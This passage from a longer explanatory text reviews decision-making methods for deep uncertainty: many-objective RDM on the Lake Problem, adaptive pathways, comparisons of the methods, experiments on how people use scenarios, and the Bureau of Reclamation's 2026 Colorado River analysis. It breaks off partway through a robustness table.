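RDM and info-gap analysis both need plans to test, and people may struggle to think of good ones when they have several conflicting goals. Joseph Kasprzyk and three colleagues, including Lempert, proposed many-objective RDM in 2013 to address this problem. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random plans, scores each on every objective and discards those that other plans beat. It combines and alters the remaining plans to make new ones, and repeats the process until the results stop improving. The final plans form a trade-off surface, where switching from one plan to another improves one objective only by worsening another. Analysts then stress-test these plans and apply scenario discovery as usual.

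Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, tested the method on the Lake Problem, the imaginary case of the town and its polluted lake. The lake's pollution, X, follows this equation:

X(t+1) = X(t) + a(t) + Y(t) + X(t)^q ÷ (1 + X(t)^q) − b × X(t)

The town releases an amount a(t) of pollution in year t, and a random amount Y(t) flows in naturally. The fraction is the pollution that returns to the water from the sediment, at a rate governed by q. The lake loses a share b of its pollution each year through natural outflow.

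The sediment creates a tipping point. Suppose that b is 0.42, q is 2 and no new pollution arrives. A lake at 0.5 gains 0.20 from its sediment and loses 0.21, so it slowly clears. A lake at 0.6 gains 0.265 and loses 0.252, so it gets dirtier until it settles at about 1.84. The tipping point is about 0.54, and beyond it the town cannot clear the lake by stopping pollution alone.

Nobody in the example knows b or q. If b is 0.1 instead, the tipping point falls to about 0.10, and even the smallest average natural inflow in the study's range would eventually push the lake past it, so no plan can keep the lake clean.

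The town has four objectives: a low peak level of pollution, as many years as possible below the tipping point, high income from the farms and factories that pollute, and few sudden changes in what they may release.

In the original version of many-objective RDM, the algorithm scores plans in a single reference future. In the lake study, that future set b, the rate at which the lake cleans itself, to 0.42, near the top of its range of 0.1 to 0.45, so the algorithm designed plans for a lake that recovers unusually fast. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) point out in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* that such a search can miss plans that are slightly worse in the reference future but more robust overall.

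Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three ways of searching for plans. The first used the reference future alone. The second repeated the search in four more futures, chosen because the first set of plans did badly in them. The third searched for robustness directly, scoring every candidate by the share of 50 futures in which it met a threshold on each objective. They also wrote the town's plan in three forms: a fixed schedule of releases, a rule that resets the release every ten years according to the state of the lake, and a rule that does so every year.

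They then retested all the plans on 10,000 futures, pooled them, and kept those that no other plan beat on robustness across the four objectives.

| Futures used in the search | Model evaluations, fixed schedule | Plans kept, fixed schedule | Plans kept, ten-year rule | Plans kept, yearly rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500,000 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 48 | 6 of 110 |
| Five, one at a time | 2,500,000 | 25 of 291 | 26 of 113 | 58 of 209 |
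| Fifty together | 15,000,000 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 22 of 22 |

Only one of the 90 fixed schedules from the single-future search survived, which is a serious weakness of the original method. Every plan from the 50-future search survived, but that search took 30 times as many evaluations and produced few plans to choose from. Its plans could also do much worse in a particular future than plans designed for it. In the reference future, its fixed schedules scored 0.053 on a combined measure of all four objectives, compared with 0.283 for the schedules designed for that future. There were exceptions, such as one of the harder futures, where the 50-future search scored highest.

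With the ten-year rule, the search method also affected the kind of plan found. Searching five futures one at a time produced cautious plans that protected the lake, while searching 50 together produced plans that earned more but were more likely to ruin it. The researchers think the sample of 50 happened to favour exploiting the lake. A town that saw only one set of plans would be misled about its options.

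Bartholomew and Kwakkel generally recommend the five-future version as a compromise. They acknowledge as a limitation that nearly all plans for the lake in their test case fail under the same conditions. This makes the lake a poor test of scenario discovery, which is most useful when different plans have different weaknesses, though it is still a fair test of how to search for plans.

### Adaptive pathways

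A plan can also work at first and fail later. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2012) proposed that planners commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. Much of the work on this method has supported large national studies such as the Delta Programme, the Netherlands' long-term programme for flood protection and fresh water.

In a later account of the method, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) work through a Dutch example about shipping on the Rhine, where large vessels cannot sail fully loaded when the river is low. For each possible action, analysts find the conditions under which it would no longer meet the target. They then run the model over many futures to see when those conditions arrive, which is the action's use-by date. The study used 30 futures, ten for each of three climate scenarios, and found that existing policy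 was already missing its target at the start.

| Action | Cost | Earliest use-by date in any future |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized ships | €40 million | 2004 |
| Small-scale dredging | €15,000–20,000 a year | 2077 |
| Large-scale dredging | €180,000–220,000 a year | after 2100 |
| Small ships | €40 million | after 2100 |

The analysts draw the results in the style of a metro map. Each action is a line, which ends in a terminal station if the action stops working. Circles mark where planners can change to another line, though they can only move forwards in time.

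The preferred route begins with small-scale dredging. Planners monitor how often the river runs low and prepare to switch to large-scale dredging or different ships if low flows become common enough. Small-scale dredging from 2003 to 2077, followed by 26 years of large-scale dredging, would cost about €6.5 million without discounting, compared with €20 million for a century of large-scale dredging. The switch would be needed in 2077 at the earliest, and in many futures it would never be needed.

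That calculation leaves out the cost of switching from one action to another. Haasnoot and her co-authors report later work in which this cost made some pathways much less attractive. Pathways also depend on signposts that give clear, early warning. If a reservoir takes 20 years to build, a signpost that gives ten years' warning of a shortage comes too late.

### Running the methods on the same problem

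The four methods leave a decision-maker with quite different things to read.

| Method | Where analysts look for failure | What the decision-maker reads | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDM | Across the full range of futures | A failure condition | Plan A fails if inflow is below 11 |
| Info-gap theory | Outwards from a best estimate | A margin | Plan A still works if the estimate of 15 is wrong by up to 4 |
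| Many-objective RDM | Across the full range, after a search has produced the plans | A trade-off surface, then failure conditions | Plans that earn the town more put the lake at greater risk |
| Adaptive pathways | Along a timeline | A route map | Dredge lightly now and be ready to switch by 2077 |

A margin is the shortest of these results, but it doesn't show which danger threatens the plan. Plan A's margin of 4 is the same whether the danger is drought or flood, and a manager would need to know which. A failure condition identifies the danger but not when it might arrive. A route map includes dates, though these depend on which future occurs. A trade-off surface can contain dozens of plans, and somebody still has to choose among them.

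Hall, Lempert and four colleagues compared RDM with info-gap theory in 2012. They applied both to four strategies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, using an economic model in which a major Atlantic current collapses if carbon dioxide passes an unknown threshold. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Sniedovich reviewed a draft and objected that the study had only 2,662 futures. With four strategies, that makes 10,648 results, few enough to check every one, so he saw no reason to search only around an estimate, as info-gap does. He is right about this study, and the similar recommendations are limited evidence that a local search is safe elsewhere, because with only four strategies to choose from they could not have differed much.

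Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) review other comparisons, with mixed results, in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*. Evgenii Matrosov and colleagues also compared RDM with info-gap theory and again found similar results. But when Matrosov, Padula and Harou (2013) compared RDM with economic optimisation on London's Thames water system, in *Selecting Portfolios of Water Supply and Demand Management Strategies Under Uncertainty*, the results were quite different. Tom Roach and colleagues found substantial differences between the plans produced with info-gap theory and with robust optimisation. In these studies, at least, the large disagreements appeared when one of the methods used an optimiser.

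Kwakkel and colleagues' study compares RDM with adaptive pathways in the most detail. They used an imaginary stretch of the Rhine delta called the Waas, with 20 possible measures against flooding and a 100-year horizon.

In the RDM analysis, the researchers first ran 5,000 futures with no new measures. Flood damage passed €50 billion in 972 of them. Scenario discovery identified a box that combined severe climate change with further urban growth, with 91 percent coverage and 90 percent density. The researchers then tested five measures, found that higher dikes and more room for the river worked best, and lowered the damage limit to €10 billion. They now needed two boxes, which together covered 64 percent of the failures, at densities of 61 and 48 percent. Finally, they strengthened the dike plan and searched for futures with over 300 deaths. The best box covered 41 percent of those, with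 a density of 54 percent.

The failure conditions therefore became much less informative as the plans improved. An official who read only the first box would get a clear explanation of why doing nothing is dangerous, but this is probably the information they needed least.

The last box still pointed to severe climate change, so the researchers used a signpost from earlier work on the Rhine, the 30-year average of the number of days with a flow below 1,200 cubic metres per second. Under the resulting plan, the authorities build dikes for a flood expected once in 500 years and raise them to a once-in-1,000-years standard if the signpost indicates severe change. This reduced costs, damage and deaths. But a 30-year average changes slowly. Fifteen years after a sudden shift in climate, half of the years in the average would still come from the old climate.

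For the pathways analysis, an evolutionary algorithm tested 1,000 sequences of measures in 200 futures each and kept 11. Dikes designed for the once-in-500-years flood, with an extra half metre of height, lasted 50 to 75 years, after which the authorities could build higher dikes or floating houses. Small and medium-sized schemes to give the river more room lasted only a few years.

Raising the dikes to the once-in-1,000-years standard was the only solution to appear in both analyses. The researchers also compared the RDM plan with each of the 11 pathways on the six measures used in the pathways search, which were the average and spread of costs, damage and deaths. In each comparison, neither plan beat the other on all six measures.

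Some of the disagreement came from the researchers' choices. They did not include the low-flow signpost among the algorithm's rules, so it could move to the next measure only if a flood of a given severity had occurred in the previous five years. For RDM, they examined 14 plans and, after the second round, worked only on improving the dikes. Another team might have continued with room for the river and recommended something else. Kwakkel and colleagues acknowledge that RDM gives analysts no direct guidance on such choices. The pathways search covered far more plans but required 200,000 model runs, compared with 70,000 for RDM.

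The comparison covers only the plans on paper and the work of producing them, so it doesn't show which plan would work better in a real delta. The researchers think the methods should be combined. Analysts could use scenario discovery to find signposts and add them to the rules in the pathways search, so that the authorities could switch measures before a flood rather than after one.

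## Experiments and interviews with decision-makers

The Waas study produced one RDM plan and 11 pathways, none of which was clearly better than the RDM plan. Planners would still have to read the results and choose, and comparing methods on paper cannot show how people do that. A smaller body of research studies how people use such results. Most of it concerns scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures. These may be stories that people write or boxes that an algorithm finds in a set of model runs.

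The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 sources, found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits often claimed for scenarios. The underlying study was by Lempert and three researchers at RAND Europe, not by opponents of scenarios. They found only one empirical study of whether scenarios improve an organisation's performance. In that study, of British water supply and IT consulting firms, those that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. But stronger firms may simply be more likely to use scenarios, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014).

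Better evidence of that kind is hard to get because firms rarely publicise how they plan, and many things besides the planning method affect how a decision turns out. Researchers have therefore mostly studied how scenarios change people's judgements, which they can measure in a day.

### Choosing a plan for a fishery

A laboratory experiment comes closest to directly testing RDM's way of presenting the future. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a plan for managing a fishery. The plan had to meet both economic and environmental goals, although key facts about the fishery were uncertain.

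*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a project description from the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions at Columbia University, sets out the original design. Participants would use an interactive model to try out options and choose a policy on catch limits for years ahead. The researchers would tell them that scientists disagreed about important inputs, such as the sustainable yield, the amount of fish that boats can take each year without running down the stock. One adaptive plan would satisfy the conflicting goals across a wide range of assumptions, but participants would have to discover it because it would not be on the starting list.

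Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023) reports on a seminar where Andrew Parker, a RAND behavioural scientist who worked on the experiment, described it. By his account, the tool involved 79 possible combinations of policies. The researchers had identified 18 of these as having relatively high expected value, and had designed five of the 18 to be robust as well. They randomly assigned each participant to a display that organised the model's results around a few distinct scenarios or to one that presented forecasts with probabilities.

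Both groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding plans with high expected value. However, Gong and colleagues found that participants who saw scenarios chose robust plans more often. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but it could still be large or small. Someone picking at random among the 18 good plans would choose a robust one 28 percent of the time.

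People who saw forecasts were also more likely than the other group to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it. Only they had probabilities, and Parker noted that this extra information didn't seem to help them.

The researchers attribute most of the difference in choices to attention, because people in the scenario group looked more closely at the worst cases. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the displays changed people's choices, because the researchers randomly assigned the displays but not how much attention people paid. Someone who already leaned towards a safe plan might study the worst cases for that reason.

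### Whether the robust plan was the right answer

The project description calls finding the adaptive plan the "correct" decision. That makes the experiment easy to score, but it assumes that robustness was the right goal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fishery has two possible catch limits, and scientists agree on an 80 percent chance that the stock will stay healthy:

| Plan | Stock stays healthy (80%) | Stock declines (20%) | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
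|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low catch limit | 60 | 50 | 58 | 50 | 20 |
| High catch limit | 80 | 10 | 66 | 10 | 40 |

The low limit is more robust by both Wald's rule and Savage's. But the high limit has the greater expected value as long as the chance of a healthy stock is above two in three. A participant who trusted the forecast and chose the high limit would be following standard decision theory. If the researchers had decided in advance that the robust plan was correct, they would count this choice as an error and conclude that the forecast display led to worse decisions.

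*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) makes this objection about research on data displays in general. Its example is a hypothetical study in which people look at election forecasts and say whether they would vote. Voting has no consequences for them in the study, so no answer is better than another, and participants can do well only by guessing what the researchers have in mind. Without a well-defined decision problem, the researchers have no formal basis for saying that one display made people's choices worse.

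The fishery task was better defined than this because participants had explicit goals and a model that showed how each plan performed. But they also needed to know how much weight to give bad outcomes relative to good ones. Unless the instructions specified that, two people could understand the display perfectly and still choose different plans.

The same paper distinguishes between failing to extract the information from a display and failing to choose the best action given one's beliefs. If the forecast group never noticed that some plans were safer, the scenario display improved its users' understanding, but if the forecast group noticed and cared less, the display changed its users' priorities. The published finding that both groups explored similarly fits a change in priorities better. However, Parker also said at the seminar that the scenario group was more likely to explore the part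 of the policy space that contained the robust plans, which fits an improvement in understanding.

RAND's researchers have a reasonable defence in this case, because all five robust plans were among the 18 with high expected value, so choosing one sacrificed little. Parker said that participants discovered they could cover many unlikely but frightening possibilities "for not that much extra cost". Most people would probably accept that trade-off if they saw it. The result is less reassuring for problems like the invented one above, where safety means a real loss of expected value and a display that draws attention to the worst case may lead people to give up too much.

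Lisa Wainger, who chaired the Delta board, suggested to Parker that the experiment involved "a little bit of a manipulation of your audience", though perhaps a beneficial one, and asked whether it was bad if people wrongly treated unlikely scenarios as equally likely. Parker replied that the researchers had taken care to tell participants that the scenarios weren't necessarily equally likely. He described research in which shoppers responded differently to ground beef labelled by its fat content, and said that a label giving both figures, 80 percent lean and 20 percent fat, had shown promise. An agency could similarly show managers both the failure conditions and whatever probabilities its experts are willing to defend.

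### Which algorithmic scenarios people prefer

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) studied scenario discovery in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, using two experiments and interviews with experts.

The experiments tested whether people would accept rotated boxes, whose limits apply to combinations of inputs. Users liked the gains in accuracy and simplicity that rotation can bring, but preferred rotated boxes mainly when the inputs in each combination were conceptually similar.

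Parker told the Delta board that people liked dimensions such as wetter or drier, hotter or colder, and more or less urbanised. Each might combine several technical inputs, but a person could still say what it meant. He concluded that analysts should accept a slightly worse rotation if it lines up better with ideas people already have. This advice is sensible and gives some support to rotating only within groups of similar inputs. However, people may like a simple box and still misread it.

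In the interviews, experts considered both hand-made and algorithmic scenarios and saw uses for each:

| | Hand-made scenarios | Scenarios from scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding | Easier | Harder |
| Relevant information | Less | More |
| Most useful for | Deciding what the problem covers | Understanding trade-offs and choosing among them |

An agency could therefore use hand-made scenarios at the start of a study and discovered ones when it has plans to compare. However, discovered scenarios are the harder format, and the agency would be using them when a mistake would do the most harm.

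Hand-made scenarios may also be harder to understand than they seem. The European Environment Agency describes a study of a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, which built its scenarios around two axes in the usual way. Observers found that project members held three contradictory interpretations of the axes. The project still went ahead and produced several publications that treated the axes differently. The boxes used in scenario discovery have at least one advantage here, since "precipitation falls by 10 percent or more" leaves less room for different interpretations than "a drier world".

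Boxes can expose readers to the conjunction fallacy. Psychologists have found that people sometimes judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events alone. Parker gave the example of a hot, urbanised future, which may feel more real than a hot future and therefore more probable, although it cannot be. Every limit an analyst adds to a box creates another conjunction. If three independent conditions each have a 50 percent chance, all three will hold only 12.5 percent of the time, but a reader may find the three-part description more convincing because it sounds more like a story.

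Parker said only that such effects "may" or "could" occur, since researchers have hardly studied them in scenario work. Few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and the tasks are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Clayton (2026), in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, similarly argues that the form of a scenario may influence how easily people can imagine and compare futures, and that narrative can sharpen judgement or mislead it. Experiments would still have to test this theoretical framework.

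### The Inland Empire workshops

RAND had an unusual chance to study working managers when it analysed the Inland Empire water plan. The agency behind the plan served about 800,000 people and expected as many as 300,000 more by 2025. RAND held four workshops there, and participants, who included the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community members, answered survey questions during the sessions. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documented the process so that researchers could refine it.

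The first three workshops compared three ways of presenting an uncertain climate, which Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, describes in a set of slides. One was a traditional set of four scenarios. The analysts picked two driving forces, the climate and the agency's success in meeting its own goals, and combined them:

| | Agency meets its goals | Agency misses its goals |
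|---|---|---|
| Slightly warmer and wetter | Shortages in 0% of years | Shortages in 0% of years |
| Hotter and drier | Shortages in 19% of years | Shortages in 42% of years |

This table is easy to read and clearly shows that meeting the goals matters if the climate turns dry. It includes only two driving forces, which the analysts chose by judgement before they knew which mattered most.

Another format was a probabilistic forecast. The analysts had probability estimates for temperature and rainfall that combined 21 climate models, giving more weight to models that reproduced the past climate well and agreed with the others. They also asked the agency's planners and community members how likely the agency was to meet its targets for recycling and for replenishing groundwater.

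The remaining format was RDM with scenario discovery. Participants saw how the plan performed across many runs and which conditions accounted for the bad results. The slides compare the survey answers for this format with those for the traditional scenarios:

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
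| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

This is close to what Parker and colleagues heard from experts, so the split between usefulness and clarity does not depend on a single group. The result in the last row is a serious problem for a public agency, because its managers have to explain their plans to elected officials and residents who will not have spent a day with RAND's analysts. Scenario discovery also did no better than the simple table on how to improve the plan, which is a little surprising because the method is meant to find a plan's weak points so that they can be fixed. Lempert does report that scenario discovery started a discussion of adaptive plans.

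The fourth workshop presented the full comparison of plans, which Knopman, Lempert and colleagues (2008) describe in a separate briefing. Participants saw the results as both scatter plots and histograms, and preferred the scatter plots. Each dot in a scatter plot represented one future, with the cost of supplying water on one axis and the cost of shortages on the other. In one unfavourable future, the agency would spend $3.4 billion on supply and lose $1.9 billion to shortages, for a total of $5.3 billion. The analysts counted any total above $3.75 billion as a failure.

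Afterwards, 35 percent of the participants said the consequences of bad climate change seemed more serious than before, and 40 percent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely. Three quarters thought the agency's planners were better able to manage the effects than they had believed. Support for spending more on water efficiency in the near term also rose. Lempert concluded that the analysis had shifted people's views but needed more work before policymakers could easily understand it.

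Perceived likelihood rose even though the 200 futures carried no probabilities. RAND's short account of the analysis, *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008), reports that the analysts included only futures in which precipitation declined. The climate models suggested that winter precipitation would probably fall by up to 20 percent but might rise by about 10 percent, and the agency's plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter.

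So the plan's 120 failures came from a sample of 200 dry futures. If the analysts had added 100 wetter futures, in which the plan never failed, the share of failures would have dropped from 60 percent to 40. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but a manager who saw a chart with more than half its dots in the failure zone could easily take it as a forecast. Some participants may have had a better reason for changing their minds, since RAND also told them about the climate projections, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

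Participants' greater confidence in the planners is just as hard to assess. It makes sense if the agency carries out its periodic reviews, which removed most of the failures in the model. But the three failure conditions accounted for only 70 percent of the original plan's 120 high-cost cases, leaving about 36 unexplained. A participant who remembered the three conditions and felt reassured might have been too confident.

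One lesson from the workshops has support elsewhere. Lempert stresses presenting possible responses alongside the uncertainty, and the European Environment Agency reports private-sector evidence that managers may reject scenarios that show threats they can do nothing about. An RDM study usually offers possible responses, which may be one reason the participants accepted bad news about their own plan.

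It is less clear how much the analysis changed what the agency did. According to the slides, it helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency and to monitor and adapt, whereas RAND's 2013 account lists extra recycling and dry-year storage alongside the reviews. RAND also notes that the agency expected many local projects, including efficiency, to be cheaper than imported water. The agency therefore had a financial reason to act early however the climate changed. By 2008 it was using the results to promote its existing plan to partners and local groups, and to argue for the more ambitious measures. This suggests that it found the analysis useful, though partly for persuading others.

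RAND developed the method, ran the workshops and reported the results, and no comparison group spent the day on another kind of analysis. The unfavourable answer about how easy the method is to explain is therefore more convincing than the favourable answers.

### How scenarios change experts' advice

Phadnis and colleagues, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied experts at a larger scale, though with hand-made scenarios instead of boxes. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments in freight infrastructure, such as highways, rail lines and ports, for the next 30 years. The agencies picked participants for their knowledge of the region. Many were executives at transport firms or government managers, and they knew the agencies would use their advice.

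In the first two workshops, each expert followed the same sequence:

1. A few days beforehand, the expert recommended for or against each investment and stated how confident they were.
2. The researchers assigned the expert to one of several scenarios by a random draw that balanced the types of organisation in each group.
3. The expert read the scenario, discussed it with a group and judged which investments would be useful or wasteful in it, partly by dividing 100 points among them.
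4. The expert answered the original questions again.
5. All the groups met, presented their conclusions and discussed which investments did well in most of the scenarios.
6. The expert answered the questions a final time.

In the third workshop, which was about flexibility, experts chose among four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside.

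| | First workshop | Second workshop | Third workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | State transport department | Ocean port | Federal transport agency |
| Choices | 16 investments | 15 investments | Strategies for 13 types of infrastructure |
| Pairs of answers, before and after | 343 | 285 | 351 |
| Result | 55% of judgements changed, with no clear change in overall confidence | 69% changed, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% | Choice of the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

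In these workshops, most individual judgements changed and the experts revised their advice, but on average they were about as confident in the new advice as in the old. Advocates often say that scenarios cure overconfidence, but two earlier experiments with students had conflicting results, with confidence falling in one and rising in the other.

Participants tended to revise their judgements in the direction of the scenario they had read. In the second workshop, 71 percent of judgements changed after participants read a single scenario. Of the changed judgements about investments that the group had rated useful in its scenario, 63 percent became more favourable, compared with 47 percent of all changed judgements. Of those about investments that the group had rated wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall.

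Part of this pattern comes from the design. The group ratings were the votes of the same people whose opinions the researchers then measured, so an expert who came to like a rail line during the discussion would both vote for it and recommend it afterwards. The workshops also had no control group. Some people will give different answers a few days apart without reading anything in between, especially on a scale with seven levels of confidence, so the figures of 55 and 69 percent must include some of these changes.

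The shift towards flexibility is easier to interpret, since random wavering would not explain why so many experts moved the same way. Support for the second most flexible strategy nearly doubled, from 12 to 23 percent. This resembles the interest in adaptive plans at the Inland Empire workshops, but it happened without a simulation or an algorithm. Considering several futures may be enough to make people value flexibility. If so, the extra difficulty of scenario discovery is justified only if it shows them which futures to worry about. After the exercise, half of the choices were still for the least flexible strategy, perhaps because the experts thought America's infrastructure needed repair in any future.

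### Noticing a wrong model

All of these studies examine how people respond to scenarios that the researchers considered sound. In the fishery experiment, the researchers used a model to determine which plans were robust and scored participants against it. Parker and colleagues asked people which description of a model's results they preferred. The managers in the Inland Empire could question the analysts who had built their model, and the transport experts had no model. No participant received a box from a model that the researchers knew to be wrong, so the results don't show whether people would notice that a model was wrong.

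A simple experiment could test whether water managers can recognize failure conditions that come from a faulty model. Researchers could give one group the real failure conditions and another group conditions from a copy of the model with an error in it, then ask both groups whether anything looked wrong. They would need both groups because managers who distrust every model would object to the faulty conditions without having noticed the error. If 60 percent objected to the faulty conditions and 55 percent to the real ones, the managers would have shown suspicion but very little ability to tell the two apart.

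How easily people notice an error would also depend on its size. If a reversed sign made the plan appear to fail when rainfall was high, most water managers would probably object. They would find it much harder to notice that a model had put the danger level for the aquifers at a 3 percent loss of inflow instead of the correct 10 percent. An omission might be even harder to notice, because nothing in the box would look strange. The European Environment Agency cites a comparison of 22 scenario studies in which none of the model-based studies included a surprise or a sudden break with the past.

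The transport workshops give some reason for concern because experts changed many of their judgements after a few hours with one scenario, yet did not become less confident. Those who had been most certain at the start were more resistant. In the second workshop they changed 37 percent of their judgements, about half the overall rate, although this is partly because people at the top of the scale could not become more confident. Strong prior knowledge might therefore protect readers from a faulty box, but it could also lead them to dismiss a correct one.

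## Use in government: the Colorado River plan of 2026

The Inland Empire workshops presented RDM to one regional agency. In January 2026, the US government published an analysis of the same kind for the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven states and Mexico.

The river has two very large reservoirs, Lake Powell behind Glen Canyon Dam and Lake Mead behind Hoover Dam, further downstream. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming make up the Upper Basin, and Arizona, California and Nevada make up the Lower Basin, which draws on Mead. The rules for moving water from Powell to Mead, and for cutting deliveries when Mead runs low, date from 2007 and expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs both dams, had to write new rules, and US law required it to first compare the alternatives in an environmental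 impact statement.

### From the Basin Study to a decision

RAND and the bureau first used RDM on the river in the Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study of 2012, usually called the Basin Study. It looked at long-term supply and demand but did not choose operating rules. The bureau then paid for several research projects on how to run Powell and Mead. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the new statement, nobody had used these methods before for an actual decision on the river that covered many kinds of effects, from hydropower to fish.

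In earlier plans, the Bureau of Reclamation usually reported risk as a percentage. Analysts ran a model on a set of possible river flows and counted the share in which Lake Powell fell below a critical level. That share depends heavily on the set of flows, and experts do not agree on which set is right. The bureau's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) concedes that such percentages did not convey the real danger and contributed to weak protection against the drought that began in 2000. It adds that research to improve predictions, under way since 2004, has brought only limited gains.

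This account is frank but perhaps generous to the people who negotiated the 2007 rules, because a better analysis would not necessarily have persuaded them to accept deeper cuts.

### Five ways of running the reservoirs

The bureau measures water in million acre-feet (maf). An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres, enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot. The three Lower Basin states normally share 7.5 maf a year. The draft compares five alternatives. The cuts in the table include assumed reductions for Mexico.

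| Alternative | Main idea | Largest yearly cut below Powell (maf) | Yearly release from Powell (maf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | Go back to the practice before 2007 | 0.6 | 8.23 in most years |
| Basic Coordination | Do what the bureau could do without new agreements | 1.48 | 7.0 to 9.5 |
| Enhanced Coordination | Balance storage between the two lakes and share cuts in proportion | 3.0 | 4.7 to 10.8 |
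| Maximum Operational Flexibility | Set cuts by the storage in seven reservoirs and by recent flows | 4.0 | 5.0 to 11.0 |
| Supply Driven | Release 65 percent of the river's average flow over the last three years | 2.1 | 4.7 to 12.0 |

The parties supplied most of these ideas, whereas an evolutionary search produced the plans in the lake study. Enhanced Coordination drew on ideas from tribes and federal agencies, conservation groups proposed Maximum Operational Flexibility, and Supply Driven combined concepts from both groups of states.

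The bureau also held six training webinars in 2023 and opened a website where anyone could design a set of rules, choose goals and see how the rules performed across thousands of futures. By November 2025, the site had 791 registered users, who had created 356 sets of rules. The bureau credits the site with a major role in shaping Maximum Operational Flexibility, and federal agencies used it to agree on the goals behind Enhanced Coordination. The bureau assumes from these numbers that many people learned to use the method, which may be true, though registrations don't measure understanding.

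### Choosing the river flows

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes 400 sequences of yearly flows, drawn from five collections. This selection matters because Quinn and colleagues had found that the choice of flow sequences could change which users of the Colorado looked vulnerable.

| Collection | How researchers made the sequences | Available | Used |
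|---|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | Replayed the record of 1988–2023 from different starting years | 36 | 36 |
| CMIP5-LOCA | Fed climate models' temperature and rainfall into a runoff model | 64 | 64 |
| Drying with Variability | Put flows from 1931–2020 in the order of ancient wet and dry spells, then added a downward trend and wider swings | 100 | 100 |
| Paleo Drought Resampled | Drew years at random from a reconstructed drought of 1576–1600 | 100 | 50 |
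| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | Arranged flows from older climate models in the order of ancient wet and dry spells | 5,600 | 150 |

The bureau used every sequence in the first three collections, which gave it 200 sequences and some continuity with earlier studies. It chose the other 200 to fill gaps. To do this, it described each sequence by 13 statistics, such as the driest ten years, the wettest single year and the long-term average. The Kennard–Stone algorithm then repeatedly added the sequence that differed most from all those already chosen.

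For example, suppose the algorithm compares sequences by one statistic, average flow. The chosen sequences average 11, 13 and 14 maf, and the candidates average 11.5, 12 and 16 maf. The candidate at 16 is 2 maf from the nearest chosen sequence, the one at 12 is 1 maf away, and the one at 11.5 is 0.5 maf away. The algorithm therefore takes the candidate at 16 first and then the one at 12.

It therefore selects outliers, which is a problem if they are errors. The largest collection included some extremely wet sequences that the bureau considered dubious. Before drawing from it, the bureau removed every sequence that was wetter, on at least one of four measures, than anything in three of the other collections. A single year of 26.45 maf or a long-term average of 16.47 maf was enough to exclude a sequence. This removed 996 of the 5,600 sequences and left 4,604.

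The river averaged 14.6 maf from 1906 to 2024 but only 12.4 maf from 2000, so scepticism about very wet futures is reasonable. But the filter excluded only wet sequences, since the bureau describes no matching rule for very dry ones. It was also a little inconsistent, because the bureau did not use CMIP5-LOCA as a benchmark yet kept all 64 of its sequences, which supply most of the wettest years in the final set. The filter matters most for results that count futures, because leaving out wet ones lowers a plan's score on any goal that drought threatens, as the all-dry sample did for the Inland Empire plan.

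The sequences in the finished set have long-term averages from about 8 maf to about 20 maf. Roughly half are drier than the average since 1988, and about a tenth average less than 11 maf. The bureau combined each sequence with three possible starting levels for the reservoirs to make 1,200 futures.

### One goal, from threshold to failure condition

The draft contains more than 100 separate analyses of robustness and vulnerability, covering 17 kinds of resource, and all of them follow the same pattern. Each begins with a performance goal in four parts, which for Lake Powell's level are:

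- **what to track:** the level of the lake each month
- **the threshold:** 3,500 feet above sea level
- **the preferred side:** above it
- **how often:** in 100 percent of months

When Lake Powell is below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam cannot generate power and the low water may put its equipment at risk. The threshold leaves a ten-foot margin above that level.

A robustness chart scores each alternative by the share of futures in which it meets the goal, which is the domain criterion again. The table gives the scores for the goal at Powell and for a similar goal at Mead, where the threshold is 975 feet.

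| Alternative | Powell never below 3,500 feet | Mead never below 975 feet |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | 20% | 25% |
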